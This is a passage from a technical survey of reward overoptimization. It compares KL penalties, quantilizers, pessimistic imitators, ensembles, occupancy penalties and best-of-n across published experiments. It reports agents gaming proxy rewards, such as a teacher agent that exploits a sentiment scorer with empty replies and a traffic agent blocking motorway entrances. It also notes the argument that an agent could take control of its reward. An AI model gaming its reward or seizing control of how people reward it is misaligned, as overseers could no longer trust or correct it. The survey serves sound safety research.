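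The proof by Cohen and colleagues pairs every program in the imitator's collection with a second one that behaves identically until $E$ and then follows $\pi$. Let $\Delta$ be the sum in the square brackets. The second program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first one's. The records have not changed this ratio, because $E$ has never happened before. Together, the second programs therefore have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under $\pi$. The density ratio is then at most $2^\Delta$, and the divergence is at most $\Delta \ln 2$.

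If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, for example, the agent needs at most 20.8 nats to switch to the new behaviour, whether it then continues for 100 steps or a million. It can also copy the imitator while it waits for a suitable event, which uses none of its budget.

More training data helps very little. The amount of data affects the bound only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have occurred, so the simplest unprecedented event still to come takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and there is always a later step with a short description, such as step $10^{100}$.

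The result matters for safety only if near-maximal scores are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that they often are, since an agent could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of how people reward it. The agent must also be capable enough to find such a strategy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic because Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly. They regard Solomonoff induction as an idealization of careful, open-minded prediction, so they would expect the problem to grow as real models predict more carefully.

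Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. The only actions that would become more likely than under the reference policy are ones that maximize the proxy, even if the reference policy is perfect. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model that played a teacher in a conversation. The base version of Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A separate sentiment model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens.

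The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a size that worked. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty high enough to prevent this stopped it from learning at all. They switched to a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and let the agent choose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

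The 20-nat agents learned to give empty replies as the student, because an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns fit more rewards into 256 tokens. The first few empty replies used much of the budget. After that, the base model predicted that the silence would continue, so each further empty reply used almost none. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns. The 10-nat agents used nearly all their budget on the same strategy but could not make silence certain.

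GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Share judged better | Share judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% against 88.7% | 4.0% against 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% against 84.7% | 29.0% against 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% against 82.3% | 14.3% against 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens but kept the total budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, even though the average divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average.

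A policy can always behave in a given way while staying within 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model only if the reference model gives that behaviour a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so they think the base model overestimates how likely this is. This is a guess, because nobody measured how often real teachers do it. An agent regularized to a perfect model of teachers could also have amplified a rare behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate the imitator's error from the general weakness of a KL budget. It shows that an agent can switch a language model to a simple behaviour with a small KL divergence. It doesn't test whether near-maximal policies are usually simple, since silence is simple for other reasons.

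### What the flaw does to a quantilizer

The theorem concerns KL regularization, but we can infer its consequence for a quantilizer from the cost bound. If the imitator gives a behaviour probability $p$, a $q$-quantilizer takes it with probability at most $p/q$, with equality if the behaviour scores highest and $p$ is below $q$. If $p = 2^{-\Delta}$ and $\Delta = 10$ bits, $p$ is about 1 in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer can then take the behaviour up to 10% of the time, and a policy with the same KL budget, 4.6 nats, can take it up to 75% of the time. At 20 bits, the behaviour is about as rare as the trading hack, and the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000.

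The quantilizer's cap now applies to the imitator's probabilities. If the imitator might do something the demonstrators never would, the quantilizer might do it too, with no cap relative to the demonstrators' behaviour, and its expected harm can be far more than 100 times theirs.

These figures assume that the quantilizer treats a whole conversation or trading day as one action. If it samples each reply separately, density ratios can compound, which happens easily with a behaviour like silence. The first empty reply is unlikely under the base model, but each one makes the next more likely, so the cap on later replies soon has little effect.

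### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a repair from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper applies pessimism to the reference policy's probabilities instead of to the proxy's scores. It keeps every plausible model of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a demonstrator to choose the action.

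Suppose two models of the human traders are plausible, with weights 0.9 and 0.1:

| Order | First model | Second model | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.50 |
| Sell | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.409 | 0.40 |
| Hack | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask a trader | – | – | – | 0.10 |

The Bayesian average assigns the hack a probability of 1 in 1,000, which an optimizer could amplify. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because one plausible model does.

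The imitator ranks the models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrators, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model always remains plausible.

As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. Dividing by a smaller reference probability makes every log density ratio larger, so

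$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrators}).$$

Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrators. If the demonstrators never do something, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator does it either. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer that samples from the pessimistic imitator would again have its cap relative to the real demonstrators.

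The repair makes the reference policy trustworthy, but a KL budget still lets the agent take rare actions, such as the hack, far more often than the demonstrators do. The guarantee is strongest for actions the demonstrators never take.

Asking for help is a burden, although it lessens over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so the probability tends to zero. The bound still allows a slow decline, only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of decisions, which is 1% after a million decisions.

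In their small simulation, an imitator sends restaurant preferences for three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing among about 530,000 models of the human agent. A client leaves if the recommendations show strong evidence of coming from the wrong preferences. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked the human about 487 times per run on average. Clients need a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so it consulted the human on roughly 4% of recommendations.

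Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues had no experimental results for it as a reference policy. Taking the lowest probability across an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. An ensemble whose members share an error doesn't. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrators to be among the models considered and $\alpha$ to be small enough, and designers have to estimate how small that is. An agent that must stay close to what people might do also gives up some of what it could achieve by acting in ways no person would.

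### Overconfident reference policies

A learned reference policy can also be too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied this in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), using simulated robots whose reference policy is a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. For each state, the network gives a normal distribution over movements, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The standard deviation shrinks towards zero in states unlike the demonstrations, even though the network has the least evidence there.

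The KL penalty then becomes enormous for small differences. If the agent's own distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12.$$

Suppose the agent's policy has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ and its mean differs from the reference policy's by 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats if the reference policy's standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is 0.1, and 97 nats if $\sigma_0$ is 0.01. The corresponding term in the training gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma_0^2$, so it becomes 100 times larger. Training becomes unstable, and the penalty pulls the agent towards the reference policy's guesses in states where they are poor.

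Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of a reference policy's variance by changing it while keeping the policy's average actions fixed. Those average actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL penalties and gradients grew and the agents learned less. At still smaller values, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

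Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because it keeps the penalty finite but still penalizes the agent for departing from poor guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from its data. To isolate the effect of the variance, they trained agents to open a door with a simulated hand, using the same average movements but different variance estimates. Agents using the Gaussian process's estimates succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those using estimates from neural networks, including ensembles, succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. The Gaussian process took longer to compute, and on another task with 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

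This remedy conflicts with the one for Bayesian imitators. A wide reference distribution in unfamiliar states makes the KL penalty small there, so the agent can explore. That is useful in a simulator, but it also gives an optimizer the freedom that Cohen and colleagues want to remove. A single distribution can be wide because experts do many different things in a state or because the records don't cover it, and the KL penalty is small in both cases. The pessimistic imitator distinguishes them by imitating the experts' variety where plausible models agree and asking for help where they don't.

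### Similar actions, different outcomes

Even when the reference policy is known exactly, an agent whose actions stay close to it can end up in very different states, because small differences can add up over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient and a proxy reward that emphasizes the cost of insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its actions are nearly the same, but over time the patient's glucose typically moves far outside the healthy range.

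A simplified version of their counterexample shows the size of the effect. Suppose an agent starts in a good state worth 1 per step and can move permanently to a bad state worth −1, which the proxy rewards. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The reference policy moves to the bad state with probability 1% per step, and the new policy with probability 2%. In the good state, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.004 nats. Yet the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%, and the average true reward falls from about 0 to −0.33.

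Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their result covers KL, chi-squared and a wide family of similar divergences, however designers scale them. Limiting the sum over steps instead of the average would capture more of the change. In the example, the average over all steps is 0.0013 nats, but the discounted sum is 0.13 nats, and that sum limits how far the time spent in each state can shift.

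They propose penalizing the difference between occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair, much like the shares of time in Kosoy's quantilal control. Their chi-squared guarantee for correlated proxies holds for these shares. The shares usually can't be calculated directly, so they train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the log density ratio, which they use to calculate the agent's penalty.

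They tested this in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, for example, the proxy is average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to block motorway entrances so that traffic already on the road could move freely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. Each penalty's figure is the median of five runs at its best strength.

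| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Chi-squared penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

In the pandemic and glucose environments, penalizing actions prevented the disaster but gave no real improvement over the reference policy. For glucose, the occupancy penalty came close to the −43.4 scored by an agent trained directly on the true reward. With KL penalties, occupancy also did better than actions in all four environments. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength of each penalty, which designers could not do in practice. In traffic control, penalizing only the states an agent visits did worse than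 penalizing actions.

Occupancy penalties still rely on the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward outside those pairs, so it could be arbitrarily bad there.

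For a language model writing a single reply, the KL divergence between occupancies equals the sum of the divergences over tokens, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. In that setting, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chi-squared penalty did slightly better than a KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 without a penalty. They expect penalties on occupancies and penalties on tokens to differ when developers train language models over conversations with several turns or with tools, where the outcome also depends on how other people and programs respond.

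## Experiments that compare the methods in trained models

Asking people to rate every reply from every partly trained language model would cost too much, so most experiments use a large reward model instead, called the gold model, and treat its score as true utility. The gold model labels pairs of replies, a smaller reward model learns from the labels and serves as the proxy, and a language model is trained to optimize the proxy. Researchers can score any reply with both models, so they can see when overoptimization begins and true utility falls while the proxy score still rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design, and most later studies use it.

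### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model's scores can differ from the labels people would give, and those labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. An experiment with a gold model can't reveal such errors, because whatever the gold model rewards counts as good.

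The gold model and the proxy may also share errors, because both are neural networks trained on similar text. For example, if both overrate long replies, the experiment records longer replies as an improvement.

Another gap is that these experiments don't cover rare disasters like the trading hack. Researchers average the gold score over a hundred to a thousand prompts, so they would probably miss a reply that appears once in a million. Reward models' scores on ordinary text also look light-tailed, so a terrible reply probably scores only a few standard deviations below average.

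Researchers often choose each method's settings by the gold score too. Designers couldn't do this in practice.

### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-$n$ and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The PPO runs included a KL penalty only when they were testing its effect.

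The density ratios of best-of-$n$, given in the section on quantilization, imply a divergence of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from its base policy is about one nat less than that of a quantilizer with the same cap on density ratios. It is 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 10 nats for best-of-60,000.

Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average gold score to zero and wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the gold score well:

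$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two curves and depend on the proxy, and $\beta$ here is not the coefficient on the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and then fall without limit. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Once a curve falls below zero, the policy is worse than the model it started from.

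The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

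PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. A policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although PPO peaked at a higher gold score.

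Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it agrees with the theory, because a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves without distinguishing real quality from proxy error.

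The falling gold score is also evidence about the errors. If true utility $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed, the average true utility of replies with proxy score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

which never falls as $u$ rises. Since the gold score did fall, at least one assumption was wrong. Gao and colleagues mostly blame replies unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and apply this far beyond the lengths it was trained on. Heavy tails alone wouldn't explain the fitted curves, since independent heavy-tailed errors would return the gold score to its starting level and not push it below.

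*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve.

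### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues tested pessimism in this design in 2023. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy had 1.4 billion, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, they mislabeled 25% of the training pairs in half of the experiments. They compared single reward models with ensembles of five, whose scores they combined using the mean, worst-case and variance-penalty rules.

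The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. With correct labels, all three ensemble rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and none overoptimized. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the mean rule overoptimized and the two pessimistic rules did not.

PPO was harder to control. The table shows the main results for the proxy with 44 million parameters:

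| Proxy | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, noisy labels | 0.2 | No overoptimization, but a much lower gold score |
| Worst case or variance penalty | 0 | Less overoptimization, but still some |
| Worst case or variance penalty, noisy labels | 0.01 | No overoptimization and no notable loss |

The KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong without pessimism as with it. Worst-case and variance-penalty ensembles also matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL coefficient tested, and their advantage was largest at small coefficients.

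The disagreement within the ensemble suggests why the pessimistic rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Under the mean rule, the policy drifted towards replies that some members greatly overrated. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little.

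The comparison between pessimism and KL is fair in that every method used the same data and gold model. But the researchers chose each method's KL coefficient by its final gold score. They also stopped PPO after a fixed number of steps, usually 3,000, so a method that moves slowly could look safe because training ended before its gold score began to fall.

### Human labels and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They used comparisons made by people and trained each policy roughly to convergence at several KL penalty strengths. Coste and colleagues instead tracked each run as it moved away from the reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this can understate the reward available at a given divergence, because longer training might find a better policy at the same divergence.

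Ensembles still helped. In summarization by best-of-$n$, with reward models of 3 billion parameters, a larger reward model judged the results against the replies of the starting policy:

| Proxy | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run, mean rule | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs, mean rule | 90% |

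The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule was generally worse. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the worst case did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models in summarization.

In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models, but also with many ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. When the members came from different pretraining runs, it happened only at the smallest reward model size.

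The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the results. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did. A judge trained on the same data as the proxy can therefore make a method look safer than it is.

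Some errors remained because all ensemble members agreed on them. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the replies that people had compared were in list form, but after training about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

A KL penalty is weak against such errors because they are not rare. If the reference policy used lists as often as the human comparisons did, raising their share from 8% to 50% would add only 0.61 nats of KL divergence. A quantilizer with any fraction below 0.16 would also allow this increase.

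The difference in data probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The wrong labels in Coste and colleagues' data add noise without consistently favouring a feature such as length, so models trained with different seeds can make different mistakes. Human comparisons can contain a slight preference for longer replies, which every ensemble member learns and the optimizer then exaggerates.

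### Staying within the reward model's data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) restrict individual tokens instead of the overall distance from a reference policy. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its training data. A token that the data would not contain at that point is "unsupported", and the training algorithm gives it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value, with no penalty for distance from the reference policy.

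The researchers first checked whether this separates reliable scores from unreliable ones. They compared replies produced during training with replies from the starting model. When the reply from training contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model on which reply was better 75.9% of the time. Otherwise, they agreed 58.1% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

They then compared their method with five baselines: PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, PPO with a limit on the proxy score, and ensembles of four models under the worst-case and variance-penalty rules. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, the policy had 7 billion, and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. The new method reached the highest gold score at all three proxy sizes, and its gold score kept rising while most baselines overoptimized. It also avoided overoptimization at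 larger KL divergences than PPO with a KL penalty did. Limiting the proxy score kept it near the limit, but the gold score continued to change.

These results come from the inventors of the method, who also implemented the baselines. Their baselines include KL penalties and ensembles separately, but not the combination that worked best for Coste and colleagues. The method also assumes that the reward model is accurate on its training data, so it can't correct a preference for lists that the data support.

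In the trading example, suppose ordinary orders come in 100 equally common kinds and the agent learns their frequencies from 10,000 records. The model from the section on uncertain reference policies gives the hack a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the agent treats anything rarer than 1 in 1,000 as unsupported, it rejects the hack and always picks the best kind of ordinary order, worth 99.5 units on average. If its cut-off is 1 in 100,000, it fails as abruptly as a pessimistic agent does, taking the hack every time because nothing restrains its choice among supported actions.

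A limit on each token also leaves a gap in language models, because every token in a reply can be supported even when the reply as a whole is extremely unlikely. Similarly, ten ordinary sell orders in a row caused the crash in the earlier example.

### Pessimism inside direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no score to subtract an uncertainty width from. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply pessimism to the policies instead. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO.

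By the closed-form solution for KL regularization, each trained policy $\pi_\ell$ implies a reward of $\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, up to a constant $\beta\zeta_\ell$ that puts the members on a common scale. The method takes the lowest of these rewards for each reply and finds the best policy for it under a KL penalty. The reference probability then cancels:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, \min_\ell \frac{\pi_\ell(a)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell}}{\pi_0(a)} \;=\; \min_\ell\, \pi_\ell(a)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell}.$$

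A reply is therefore likely only if every member gives it a reasonable probability. Suppose, with the constants at zero, that two members give three replies these probabilities:

| Reply | First member | Second member | Lower of the two | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The lower probabilities add up to only 0.65. To sample from the final policy, the program draws a reply from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that reply, divided by the probability the drawn member gives it. Otherwise it draws again. Here it accepts 65% of draws, and it needs more draws when the members disagree more. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator also takes the lowest probability across models, but with the remaining probability it asks a person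 to decide.

Barla and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of prompts and replies, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data covers one good policy rather than all policies. Their result doesn't require knowing how likely the recorded replies were under the model that wrote them, which matters because popular datasets include replies from commercial models that don't reveal those probabilities.

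In experiments, the method consistently improved on DPO for three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it also did well with a 34-billion-parameter model. DPO already includes a KL penalty, so the comparison measures what pessimism adds to KL regularization, not which of the two is better alone. All ensemble members start from the same pretrained model, so they can still share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models.

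### Tuning best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ can overoptimize too, because sampling more responses turns up more that the proxy overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a threshold for such methods beyond which true reward falls while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. A good $n$ is near this threshold, and finding it requires some measure of true reward.

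*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes best-of-$n$ selection more cautious by adding pessimism. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-$n$ as $n$ increased, but kept improving with the pessimistic version. The problems have known answers, so the experiment needed no gold model.

Soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ samples and picks one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their scores. This hedges against a single overrated sample. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The unsteered policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and soft selection from 75 samples raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of this gain because it is close to choosing at random.

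Soft best-of-$n$ combines the exponential weighting of KL regularization with ordinary best-of-$n$'s cap on density ratios. In the trading example, ordinary best-of-$n$ does best with nine samples. It takes the hack about nine times in a million, and its expected true utility is $90 - 9 = 81$, close to the best quantilizer's 86. Soft selection with $\beta = 5$ takes the hack almost as often, because the hack outscores every ordinary order by at least 100 units and the agent chooses it whenever it is drawn. The soft weighting protects against moderate errors, but the cap is what limits the hack's probability to nine in a million. Without the cap, KL regularization at the same $\beta$ takes the hack 99.99% of the time.

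Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the right amount of optimization depends on the proxy's training data. For normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that a policy within a KL budget of $K$ nats, using $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry information only about the replies that appear in them, of which at most $2pM$ on average are relevant. With $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, the second limit is 6.4 nats, so a larger KL budget has no further benefit and only adds risk. Ten times as much data would raise the limit to 8.7 nats and the greatest possible gain by 17%.

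They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 replies and applied to them both best-of-$n$ and the exponential weighting of KL regularization. The highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ under both methods. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the experiments don't firmly establish the square-root form.

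This is an unusually even comparison of a capped method with an exponential one, but it can't show the main difference between them. Weighting 8,192 samples can't make any of them more than 8,192 times as likely, so the KL method had a cap too. Replies rarer than about one in 10,000 would also usually be missing from a prompt's samples.

### Which methods have met on equal terms

The table covers the main comparisons, including those from earlier sections.

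| Methods | Who compared them | How even the comparison was |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism and a KL penalty | Coste and colleagues; Dai and colleagues | Same proxies and gold model within each study. Coste and colleagues chose KL strengths by gold score, and Dai and colleagues were testing their own rival method |
| Single models and ensembles, across KL penalties | Eisenstein and colleagues | Same tasks, trained to convergence, with two judges |
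| Best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning | Gao and colleagues | Same proxies, but KL divergence means different things for the two |
| Best-of-$n$ and exponential weighting | Aouad and colleagues | Same replies, but the researchers compared how well a scaling law fits, not which method scores higher |
| Chi-squared and KL penalties | Huang and colleagues; Laidlaw and colleagues | Huang and colleagues used equal settings that regularize unequally, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strengths by true reward |
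| Quantilization and imitation | Carey | Same demonstrations, but no KL penalty or pessimism |

The comparison between pessimism and a KL penalty has the strongest support, but its results depend on where the labels come from. None of these studies compares quantilization with either method. Best-of-$n$ is the nearest substitute for quantilization, but the studies that use it mostly treat it as a way to apply optimization pressure, not as a safeguard.

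Only the experiments by Kwa and colleagues and those with Rényi divergences had heavy-tailed errors, which the researchers built into the proxy. Neither study included pessimism or a quantilizer. The ranking of the methods in the trading example is therefore a theoretical prediction that no experiment with language models has tested.

### Why combinations do better

Pessimism allows a weaker KL penalty because the KL guarantee depends on how badly the proxy overrates actions, and subtracting a width reduces the overrating wherever the ensemble disagrees. Suppose one bad reply has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, and the proxy overrates it by 10 units compared with all the others. Keeping its probability at 1% requires $\beta = 4.3$. If pessimism cuts the overrating to 2 units, $\beta = 0.87$ is enough. A reply that is truly one unit better then becomes about 3.2 times as likely relative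 to the others, instead of 1.3 times. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, pessimism likewise allowed a much smaller KL coefficient and so a higher gold score.

The KL penalty also helps pessimism. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, so most replies stay in the region where disagreement between members is informative, provided the reward models learned from similar replies.

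However, part of the combination's advantage comes from how the experiments are designed. A combination includes each single method as a special case, with the other's strength set to zero. If researchers choose both strengths by gold score, the combination can hardly score lower than either method alone, even if designers could not have found those settings without a gold model.

Combining the two also leaves errors that are both shared and common, such as the preference for lists. The ensemble doesn't disagree about them, and moving towards them takes little KL divergence. Collecting new human comparisons during training is a more direct remedy. Gao and colleagues estimate its effect from their reinforcement-learning curve. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the total gain is

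$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

Using four rounds instead of one therefore adds $1.4\,\beta d$ to the gold score. This estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, that the total distance is the sum of the distances from each round, and that people's new comparisons correct the old errors. If people still slightly prefer lists, each new reward model will learn the same preference.
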